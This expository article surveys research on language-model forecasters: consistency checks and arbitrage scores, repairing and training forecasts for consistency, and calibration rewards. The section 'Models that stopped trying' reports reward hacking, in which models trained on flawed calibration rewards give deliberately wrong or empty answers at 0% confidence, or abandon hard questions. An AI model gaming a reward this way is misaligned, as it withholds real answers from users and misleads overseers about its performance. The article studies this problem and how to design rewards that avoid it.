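If a language model gives a 70% chance that a country will hold an early election by 2028, it may not be possible to score that forecast until the end of 2028. Forecasts on past questions can be scored immediately, but the model may have seen the outcomes in training. Consistency checks don't need outcomes, so they can also be run immediately. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of such checks, including 3,000 on questions that resolve in 2028. They and later researchers found that more consistent models tend to forecast better. But making a particular model more consistent has improved its forecasts modestly at best, and has sometimes made them worse.

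### The profit a trader could guarantee

A trader can make a guaranteed profit from contradictory forecasts, as the experimenters did in the money pumps. If the forecaster never changed its prices, the trader could repeat the bets forever, and the profit would not measure the size of the contradiction. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market whose price moves as the trader bets. Moving the price of a statement from p to q earns the trader ln(q/p) dollars if the statement is true and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) dollars if it is false. The arbitrage measure is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

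Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that the central bank will cut interest rates this year, a 60% chance that house prices will rise if it does, and a 40% chance of both. The first two answers imply only 30% for both. The trader's best plan is to raise the first two prices and lower the third (profits in cents):

| Question | Forecast | Trader's price | Cut, prices rise | Cut, prices don't rise | No cut |
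|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate cut | 50% | 53.5% | +6.68 | +6.68 | −7.15 |
| Price rise if there is a cut | 60% | 65.2% | +8.26 | −13.83 | no bet |
| Both | 40% | 34.8% | −13.83 | +8.26 | +8.26 |
| Total | | | +1.11 | +1.11 | +1.11 |

Paleka and colleagues count a guaranteed profit of one cent or more for the trader as a failure, so this model narrowly fails. Giving 50% to a statement and 60% to its denial is about equally bad. An error of the same size earns the trader more when the probabilities are near 0% and 100%. For example, answers of 89% and 1% also miss the correct sum by ten points, but they give the trader 5.7 cents.

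### Which checks go with accuracy

Paleka and colleagues ran the benchmark's ten checks on 15 versions of eight models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Some versions wrote out their reasoning before answering. For each check, most versions answered 500 sets of related questions. Paleka and colleagues compared the results with each version's Brier scores on 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 questions based on news articles. In the table, a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

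| Check | Rule | Does always saying 50% pass? | Correlation, websites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | two wordings of A get the same answer | yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | if A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
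| Disjunction | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | yes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | yes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | no | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) · P(B if A) = P(A and B) | no | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | P(A) · P(B if A) · P(C if A and B) = P(A and B and C) | no | 0.78 | 0.75 |
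| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(B) · P(A if B) + P(not B) · P(A if not B) | yes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

On the news questions, the three checks with the highest correlations are the three that a forecaster who always says 50% would fail. This fits the finding that people's coherence is a better sign of knowledge when it is hard to achieve without knowledge. The pattern is weaker on the website questions, where the "but" check has a correlation of only 0.20.

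The combined correlations are a little higher than those between Brier scores and errors on the MMLU exam, which were 0.55 and 0.38. But the combined correlations are uncertain. Paleka and colleagues excluded forecasters that did worse than always saying 50%, because including them would have made the result look stronger. That left at most 14 forecasters, several of them the same model used in two ways. With so few, a correlation below about 0.53 could easily be due to chance.

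Newer models show a stronger link between consistency and accuracy. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, September 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model saw a stock's last 60 daily returns and answered 14 separate questions about the next day's return, on 100 combinations of stock and date. A program found the most profitable set of bets against all 14 answers together. In one case, a model gave a 40% chance to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to one or the other. A trader who bets a third of a dollar on the small fall, the same on the small rise, and the same against "one or the other" makes 1.1 cents for certain.

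The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but ranking the models by profit or by Brier score gave nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some models' training data may have included the actual returns. A model that had memorized them would be both coherent and accurate, so memorization could explain part of the correlation.

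Coherence also depended on the prompt. GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when it saw all 14 questions at once, but much less coherent when the prompt included the asker's gut estimate of "around 70%". A real news headline about the company also made it less coherent, although a headline can only add information. Rankings by coherence are therefore meaningful only if every model gets the same prompt.

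### Repairing forecasts by trading against them

If consistent models forecast better, it is natural to try making a model consistent. Paleka and colleagues built a system called ArbitrageForecaster to do this:

1. It takes a question and writes related ones, such as the question's negation.
2. It asks an ordinary model for a separate forecast on each.
3. It works out the prices that the trader would set, which are always consistent with one another.
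4. It returns the trader's price for the original question as its new forecast.

With the house-price example, it would raise the forecast of a rate cut from 50% to 53.5%.

One round doesn't guarantee consistency, because the system repairs each question against a different set. If three successive paraphrases get 50%, 60% and 70%, the first becomes about 55% and the second about 65%. Further rounds, which use already repaired forecasts as their starting point, bring the answers closer together. But they are expensive. Four rounds with all ten checks would cost about $2,500 per question even on the cheap model GPT-4o mini, so the researchers tried only a few checks. These are the results on the news questions after four rounds, with guaranteed profits in cents:

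| Measure | Original model | Repaired on negation | Repaired on paraphrase | Repaired on both | Repaired on expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 3.6 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Paraphrase | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Expected evidence | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Conjunction | 0.6 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Conditional | 6.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| All ten checks | 3.0 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
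| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Every repair reduced errors on the check it targeted. Repairing on negation cut negation errors by almost 90%, but more than doubled errors on the held-out conditional check and made the Brier score 9% worse. Repairing on expected evidence improved consistency on all ten checks and made the Brier score 6% better. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method does not reliably improve accuracy, which is fair, but the two gains in accuracy deserve as much attention as the two losses. Nearly all of the change in Brier score from these single-check repairs came in the first round. Later rounds made the forecasts more consistent on the targeted check but not more accurate.

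The gain from paraphrases probably comes from better reporting of what the model already knows. The repair averages two forecasts of the same event, so some of their random error cancels out. The repair for negation also averages two forecasts, but models may be worse at negated questions. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found this with a newer model, GPT-5.1, whose Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their negations. Giving both answers equal weight can therefore make the forecast less accurate than the better answer alone.

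### Why the correlation need not survive

A model that knows more about politics and reasons better will give forecasts that are both more accurate and more consistent, which can produce a strong correlation between accuracy and consistency across models. ArbitrageForecaster makes one model's forecasts more consistent without adding to the model's knowledge, so the correlation doesn't show that it will also make them more accurate.

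The coherentization theorem doesn't close this gap, because it covers only the total score for a set of questions. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, so the nearest consistent answer is 45% for both. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, the repair makes the first forecast wrong when it had been exactly right. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) proves that no repair made without knowing outcomes can guarantee a better score on a single chosen question.

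Such repairs can still improve forecasts on average. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026), moving language models' forecasts to the nearest consistent set lowered the mean Brier score by about 5% across models and checks. Yuan and colleagues found an improvement of 2.8% on their original questions.

### Training on consistency

Training can change a model much more than a repair can, for better or worse. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trained a small Qwen model on facts, not forecasts, and penalised it by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against its probabilities. The typical profit from betting on a statement and its negation was 0.3 cents per dollar staked, compared with 33 cents for models trained on the facts alone. But two of the four runs collapsed, giving some answers that were close to 50% and others that were extreme and consistent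 but no longer related to the truth.

Dragonevskiy then added a Brier penalty on statements whose truth was known. Eight of ten new runs stayed stable, and accuracy on held-out facts was 85%, compared with 83% for models trained without either penalty. The models also became more consistent on transitivity, a check not used in training. With a larger model, one of four runs still collapsed.

Yuan and colleagues ran the best test on real forecasts. GPT-5.1 searched the web, made a forecast and explained it. Another model wrote about six related questions for each original, and GPT-5.1 forecast those too. The researchers then trained a smaller Qwen model to read the whole group of forecasts and explanations and produce new probabilities. Its loss had three roughly equal parts: the Brier score on questions with known outcomes, a consistency loss, and a penalty for moving far from the original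 forecasts.

They tested it on 1,587 questions published after the Qwen model's release. Its Brier score was 0.138, compared with 0.152 for GPT-5.1's original forecasts, an improvement of 9.3%. Contradictions fell by more than 80%. Yuan and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time and tried simpler alternatives. In this table, negative numbers are improvements on the original forecasts:

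| Method | Brier score | Probabilities that should sum to 100% | Probabilities in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Without the consistency loss | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten forecasts of the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Without GPT-5.1's explanations | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten forecasts, no training | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
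| Nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to reconcile its own forecasts | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The consistency loss did not make the forecasts on the original questions more accurate. The Brier score was slightly better without it, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.70). Replacing the related questions with repeats of the same question also made no significant difference. Removing the explanations reduced accuracy the most, eliminating most of the method's gain. Since the Qwen model did no new research, it seems to have learned from past outcomes how to weigh GPT-5.1's evidence better. The two methods that removed every contradiction were among the least accurate, and one did worse than no correction.

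The consistency loss was still useful. People who plan around several related forecasts need them to agree, and Yuan and colleagues achieved this without measurably reducing accuracy. The loss probably also improved the answers to the related questions, most of which have no recorded outcome to train on. If a forecast is accurate, a forecast on the negated question that agrees with it is accurate too. The full method lowered the Brier score on negated questions by 20%, to 0.141, almost as good as on the originals.

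The reverse effect is easier to see, as training for accuracy tends to make models more consistent. Yuan and colleagues' model, when trained without a consistency loss, still removed between a third and two thirds of each kind of contradiction, though it did see the related forecasts side by side. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 forecasting questions made from news articles, rewarding only correct answers and good Brier scores. Its forecasts became more accurate. On Paleka and colleagues' long-range questions, its arbitrage score improved by 44%, and its score on a second consistency measure, based on statistical tests, improved by 19%.

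## What do language models learn when calibration is rewarded?

Engineers can improve a model's calibration by correcting its confidence after training or by rewarding calibration during training. A reward can change the model's answers as well as its confidence, while a correction need not. Rewarding calibration alone teaches a model to give wrong answers on purpose. If training also rewards right answers enough, models stay about as accurate and their stated confidence becomes much better calibrated. Much of that improvement, and sometimes nearly all of it, comes from lowering their average confidence.

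### Correcting confidence after training

The standard correction is temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's score z for each possible answer by the same number, T, before turning the scores into probabilities:

probability of answer i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

Scores of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4% when T is 1, and 63%, 23% and 14% when T is 2. The first answer still ranks highest, but with less confidence. Engineers choose the T that gives the best logarithmic score on a separate set of questions with known answers.

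Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that adjusting this one number often worked as well as or better than more elaborate corrections. It cut the ECE of one image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%. A correction with thousands of adjustable numbers raised the same classifier's ECE to 25.5% because it fitted chance patterns in the sample.

Temperature scaling doesn't change the classifier's answers, so it improves only how the classifier reports its confidence. On yes-or-no questions, it also keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so the classifier's discrimination stays the same. With more than two options, the order can change. The correction works only as long as new questions resemble the ones engineers used to choose T.

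Other methods change the training itself, and these can do harm. Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021) argued in *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement* (first called *On the Dark Side of Calibration for Modern Neural Networks*) that many of them reduce discrimination. They withdrew the paper in 2022 because of an error in a proof that, they said, invalidated the results.

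Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence for the same concern in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*. They measured discrimination by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For one image classifier, AUROC was 0.91 after ordinary training, 0.82 after label smoothing, which trains a model to aim for slightly less than full certainty, and 0.87 after mixup, which trains it on blends of two images. A third method, focal loss, made no difference.

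Zhu and colleagues explain that such methods often just lower average confidence to match accuracy, which brings the confidence of right and wrong answers closer together. The damage depends on how people use the confidence, though. With a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the right answers, mixup let through fewer errors than ordinary training did (41% versus 45%). *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) also found that many popular calibration methods make errors harder to detect.

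### Why a deliberately wrong answer can pay

Language models can state their confidence in words, and reinforcement learning can reward them for it. The model writes an answer and a confidence, and a program checks the answer and assigns a reward. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the stated confidence, so it doesn't penalize wild guesses or encourage the model to express doubt.

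A model rewarded only by the Brier score for its confidence in its own answers can always get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. Weather forecasters can't do this because they have no control over whether it rains, so their best strategy under the Brier score is to report the probabilities they believe.

Suppose the reward is minus the squared error of the stated confidence. A model that is right with probability p, and honestly says so, expects:

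−p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = −p(1 − p)

Suppose a model's only reward is the negative squared error of its stated confidence. If it has a 70% chance of answering correctly and states 70% confidence, its expected reward is −0.21. If it instead writes nonsense and states 0% confidence, its error and reward are both zero. Zero is the highest possible reward, so the model does best by answering every question wrongly.

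Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add one point for a right answer. The expected reward for an honest answer becomes p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. The model now does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. The size of the bonus matters, as does the choice of scoring rule:

| Reward | Honest, right 30% of the time | Honest, right 70% | Honest, right 90% | Wrong on purpose, 0% confidence |
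|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty only | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.09 | 0 |
| One point, minus the Brier penalty | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0 |
| One point, minus twice the Brier penalty | −0.12 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0 |
| One point, minus a logarithmic penalty | −0.31 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0 |

With the double penalty, a model gains by giving up on any question it has less than a 50% chance of getting right. With the logarithmic penalty, the threshold is about 65%.

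Damani and colleagues prove that, with a bonus of λ for a right answer, greater accuracy always raises the expected reward if the penalty at any confidence p is at most λ larger for a right answer than for a wrong one. For the Brier score this difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of one point is exactly enough. For the logarithmic score the difference grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no fixed bonus is enough.

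*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to rewards whose bonus varies with confidence. If a reward already makes honest confidence the best policy, the only further requirement is that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at confidence near zero. The Brier penalty alone fails, because at 0% confidence a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. With the one-point bonus, both earn 0, so it passes. A logarithmic penalty can also pass if engineers give it a small enough weight and keep confidence between about 0.5% and 99.5%.

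### Models that stopped trying

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to exploit this loophole when Damani and colleagues trained it further with only the Brier penalty. The model already answered 63% of a set of factual questions correctly, but the training taught it to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Its accuracy fell to zero, while its ECE and Brier score became perfect, even though the Brier score usually exposes empty forecasts.

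Tan and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model with several rewards. One of their tests was a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the paragraphs missing. These are the shares of right answers:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| One point, minus the Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
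| One point, minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| One point, minus a logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Consistent with the theory, the model trained under the double penalty lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. Some answers became "Unknown" with 0% confidence. A user might prefer that to a guess, but a model that stops attempting hard questions also stops learning to solve them. This is easy to miss when the model gives up on only some questions, because its overall accuracy can still rise during training if it improves on the ones it continues to answer.

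A flawed reward does not always do damage, so a training run that goes well is weak evidence that the reward is safe. The double penalty barely reduced accuracy on one collection of maths problems, but reduced it to zero on a harder one. When Damani and colleagues tried the logarithmic penalty on HotpotQA, their model still got 59.5% right. The same reward made the model give up completely on an artificial task of guessing the next of five random outcomes, where it could rarely be confident.

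### How much of the gain is discrimination?

With the one-point bonus, Damani and colleagues found large gains in calibration and almost no loss of accuracy. They trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA and also tested the models on six sets of questions from other sources:

| Test | Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
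| HotpotQA | Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | The same, with a separate model judging confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| HotpotQA | One point, minus the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Six untrained tests | Before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Six untrained tests | Reward for right answers only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
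| Six untrained tests | The same, with a separate model judging confidence | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Six untrained tests | One point, minus the Brier penalty | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained with the ordinary reward gave nearly full confidence to every answer, so its Brier score on HotpotQA equals its error rate, 0.37. If its confidence had been 63% every time, matching its average accuracy, its score would have been 0.63 × 0.37, about 0.23. Most of the fall from 0.37 to 0.21 under the calibration reward therefore required only knowledge of average accuracy. The rest came from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, which the ordinary model couldn't do at all. The model rewarded for calibration used the whole range of confidence, and its accuracy rose with its confidence.

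A model can reach a low ECE by learning little more than how often it is right. A variant that rewarded only the confidence, and left the answers out of the training, had an ECE of 0.08, much better than 0.37, but its AUROC was 0.53 and its Brier score 0.24. The full method had a similar result with another model, OLMo 2, whose ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.38 to 0.09 while its AUROC reached only 0.58.

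On the untrained tests, the Qwen model's confidence still separated right from wrong answers, but it was often too high or too low. The model got 91% of the questions right on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and 12% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. Its ECE was 0.30 on the first and 0.34 on the second. Because its accuracy was so close to the extremes, its confidence must have been mostly too low on the easy test and too high on the hard one. It seems to have carried over some of the confidence that suited its training questions, much as students given calibration feedback became too cautious on easy slides.

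On CommonsenseQA, the model with the ordinary reward even looked better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.09. Its overconfidence happened to suit a test where nearly every answer was right, but its AUROC was still 0.50. Damani and colleagues call this a spurious correlation.

There is little sign that the calibration reward taught the model new facts. When asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018, the model made up a name and reported 25% confidence, while the ordinary model gave a different wrong name and reported 100% confidence. The calibration-trained model was slightly more accurate on tests it hadn't been trained for, but almost all of that gain came from two sets of maths problems, which had no counterpart in the training.

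The stated confidence was still useful for combining answers. When the researchers asked each question several times, weighting the votes by confidence gave more accurate results than a plain majority vote. The model also did better than the ordinary model on a consistency check it was not trained on. Its confidence in incompatible answers to the same question summed to about 100% on HotpotQA. On other tests the sum was often too high, but closer to 100% than the ordinary model's.

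The researchers also prompted the model to write an analysis of its doubts before stating its confidence, which helped less than the reward did. The analysis reduced the ordinary model's ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the model with the calibration reward reached 0.09 without one. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the calibration reward to the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning as well as in its final answer.

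In a second experiment, on maths, the calibration reward raised AUROC from 0.47 to 0.67 and left accuracy at about 73%. A version first trained on 500 examples of careful self-criticism reached an AUROC of 0.78, but its accuracy on other subjects was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without those examples. It often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer box. Telling it not to put arbitrary numbers there raised accuracy to 49.8%, so the model still had most of the knowledge it seemed to have lost.

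A separate model that judges confidence did almost as well as the calibration reward on HotpotQA and better on maths, where its AUROC was 0.78 against the reward's 0.67. The reward did better on unfamiliar questions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, says that a fair comparison would give both approaches the same data, model and computing power. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the reward itself produces the advantage on unfamiliar questions.

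### How cautious should the reward make a model?

Rewards that all make honesty the best strategy can still produce different models, because real training never reaches the ideal. Tan and colleagues designed a range of such rewards, some punishing overconfidence more than underconfidence and others the reverse. The models mostly leaned toward the error their reward punished less, while their accuracy usually stayed close to that of a model rewarded only for right answers.

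An engineer could use this to make a medical model err on the side of caution. But the main measure in these comparisons is accuracy minus average confidence, which shows only whether a model is overconfident or underconfident on average, not whether it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

### Training confidence while the answers stay fixed

Another way to close the loophole is to stop the reward from affecting the answers. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, let a Llama model answer first, then asked for a confidence from 0 to 10 and trained it only on that number. They used a logarithmic penalty, which is safe here because the model can't earn anything by changing its answer. They trained on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested on two other sets as well:

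| Test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trained) | 63.1% → 63.1% | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.86 |
| MedQA, medical questions (untrained) | 50.7% → 51.6% | 0.45 → 0.11 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| CommonsenseQA (untrained) | 68.6% → 71.6% | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.54 → 0.64 |

The model got better at reporting its confidence, which is much more than becoming less confident overall. On TriviaQA, its confidence went from barely separating right answers from wrong ones to separating them well. On CommonsenseQA, its discrimination improved but its ECE didn't, so ECE alone would not have shown the gain.

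Before training, the model already contained information about whether its answers were correct. Agreement among repeated answers gave an AUROC of 0.82 on TriviaQA, and a small classifier that read the model's internal activity did equally well. Training taught the model to express this information as a number, which takes much less computation than asking the same question many times. Other models also improved, including a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, whose AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.91, though its ECE was still 0.15.

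It is unclear why this approach worked so much better than the similar variant in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which reached an AUROC of only 0.53. Damani and colleagues suspect the model they started with. It had already been trained for accuracy for a long time, which may have made its outputs less varied and harder to adjust. The questions also differed. In trivia, a model may recognise whether it knows a name, while HotpotQA requires it to judge a chain of reasoning.

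### Learning from real events

Forecasting removes the loophole because the event's outcome determines whether the forecast is right. The Brier score therefore rewards both knowledge and honest reporting without a bonus.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. In a larger run they added 100,000 computer-generated questions. The model saw news headlines from before each forecast date, and it met each question only once, in date order, so that it couldn't memorise outcomes. The researchers tested it on 1,265 later questions:

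| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After training, average of seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| After training with a different algorithm | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Better calibration probably explains only a small part of the gain. If the gaps between confidence and frequency were similar in every bin, the Brier score's calibration component would have fallen from about 0.008 to 0.004, while the total score fell by 0.025. Uneven gaps would make the calibration component larger, but most of the improvement seems to come from discrimination.

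Some of that may come from averaging seven forecasts, which reduces random error, and from better formatting, since the researchers scored an unreadable answer as if it were 50%. But the best model from the smaller run scored 0.199 before they tried averaging. The model probably learned to weigh headlines better, and it may have picked up recent facts from the outcomes of its training questions, both of which would count as better knowledge.

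The market was still far more accurate than the model, but in a simulation that bet one share on every test question, the model made a profit of $52, compared with $39 for o1. A forecaster can be less accurate than the market overall and still have information that the price doesn't reflect, though a simulated profit of this size is modest evidence that the model did.

*AlphaBet* (2026) applies a similar reward to agents that use software tools and can update a forecast on several dates. Chandak and colleagues' model, which became more consistent and more accurate with training, also learned partly from Brier scores.

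Proper scores can still produce bad forecasts if the training algorithm distorts them. GRPO, a common algorithm, compares several answers to the same question and divides the differences in reward by their spread. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and a model tries forecasts of 90% and 100%:

| Outcome | Penalty for saying 90% | Penalty for saying 100% |
|---|---|---|
| It happens (90% of the time) | 0.01 | 0 |
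| It doesn't happen (10% of the time) | 0.81 | 1 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.10 |

When the model succeeds nine times out of ten, an honest forecast of 90% has a lower average penalty than a forecast of 100%, because the overconfident forecast is penalized more heavily for the rare failure. But GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so the 100% forecast's advantage of 0.01 after a success counts as much as its disadvantage of 0.19 after a failure. Because successes are nine times as common, the model learns to forecast 100%.

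Turtel and colleagues saw this happen. With standard GRPO, 39% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 8% when they left out the division. One model gave a probability of exactly 0% that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference, although it had written "almost zero" in its reasoning. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such extreme forecasts probably indicate that a model has stopped searching and reasoning properly, and suggests stopping training early. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues also left out the division when they trained models to state their confidence.

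## How can cosmetic improvement be detected?

To find out why an assessor's score rose, an evaluator needs the assessor's answers from before the feedback and a set of questions with known answers that the feedback did not cover. The evaluator can then run several tests that suit both people and models. Each test can give a misleading result, so using more than one is safer.

### Three assessors whose calibration improved

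Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara forecast events of which 40% happen. Before feedback, each gives half the events a 90% chance and the rest a 10% chance. Then all three receive calibration feedback and forecast again. The numbers are invented:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | How often those events happen | ECE | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, before | 90% or 10% | 60% or 20% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
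| Ann, after | always 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Ben, after | 60% or 20% | 60% or 20% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Cara, after | 70% or 20% | 65% or 15% | 0.05 | 0.0625 | 0.18 |
| Base rate for everything | always 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Old forecasts, corrected by formula | 60% or 20% | 60% or 20% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Cara did worst by ECE, although she is the only one who got better at telling the events apart. A separate score for discrimination shows her improvement, and also shows that Ann's forecasts no longer carry any information about individual events. Ann's Brier score still improved because her old forecasts were so overconfident that they scored worse than always forecasting the base rate.

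The last two rows are simple baselines. Ann does only as well as a forecaster who knows nothing but the base rate. Ben does only as well as his own old forecasts after a formula has changed every 90% to 60% and every 10% to 20%. His reporting has usefully improved, but there is no sign that he knows more. Only Cara does better than the formula, by 0.02. If the feedback is about consistency, the equivalent baseline is the old answers after coherentization, which adjusts them to be consistent with each other.

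For a fair comparison, the evaluator should fit the formula to the practice questions that the assessors got feedback on, then apply it to their pre-feedback forecasts for the new questions. This is easy with a model, because the version from before the feedback can still answer the new questions. People have to answer them before the feedback, without learning the outcomes, and again afterwards. A control group should also answer twice, without feedback.

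Beating the formula does not prove that an assessor has learned something about the world. A forecaster who knew more than they were willing to say could beat it by becoming less cautious. The Llama model that Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained got much better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, but its repeated answers already contained most of that information before training. An evaluator can look for such unused knowledge in the earlier version, for example by asking it the same question several times and measuring how often its answers agree.

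The mix of questions can also distort a comparison. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a test in which half the questions are coin tosses and half are rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses has a Brier score of 0.125. Another who knows nothing about the rare events but cuts their score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15 gets a better (lower) overall score of about 0.10. Evaluators should therefore compare forecasts on each kind of question with the base rate for that kind.

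### How many questions a test needs

A gain as small as Cara's could be luck. The number of resolved questions needed to detect it is:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)²

Here d is the gain in Brier score, and s is the standard deviation of the per-question difference between the two forecasts' scores. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. If s is 0.15 and d is 0.02, n is 21², or about 440 questions. Detecting a gain half as large would take about 1,760. With only 100 questions, the test would miss Cara's improvement almost three times in four.

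The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If they come in groups of five about the same event, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the test needs about 790 questions instead of 440.

Asking more people the same questions does not solve this problem. Nane and Cooke examined a study in which 20 experts estimated 16 quantities related to ice sheets. They looked at where each true value fell within each expert's range of possible values. Differences between the questions explained 55% of the variation in these positions, and differences between the experts explained only 2%. The experts tended to be wrong about the same things, so adding another 20 experts would have provided much less evidence than adding another 16 questions.

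Forecasters can also exploit related questions. Suppose every question in a test depends on an election that either party is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster says 50% throughout and scores 0.25. A gambler assumes that one party will win and gives 90% to everything that would follow. The gambler scores 0.01 if that party wins and 0.81 if it loses, which is much worse on average but beats the honest forecaster half the time. A developer who tests many models and keeps the one with the best score may be choosing a lucky gambler. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods and moving the date from which they forecast each time, so that one election can't decide all the results.

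### Errors that cancel out within a group

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still give everyone the wrong probability. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a test that assigns a 60% risk of cancer to each patient in a group, 60% of whom have it. If everyone in one half of the group has cancer and only 20% of the other half do, the 60% estimate is 40 percentage points too low for the first half and 40 points too high for the second.

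They measure this error with the grouping loss, which is how much the true probabilities vary among cases that received the same forecast. For the Brier score, it is the average squared distance between each case's true probability and the average for its group, here 0.4² = 0.16. The expected Brier score then has three parts:

Brier score = calibration error + grouping loss + unavoidable uncertainty

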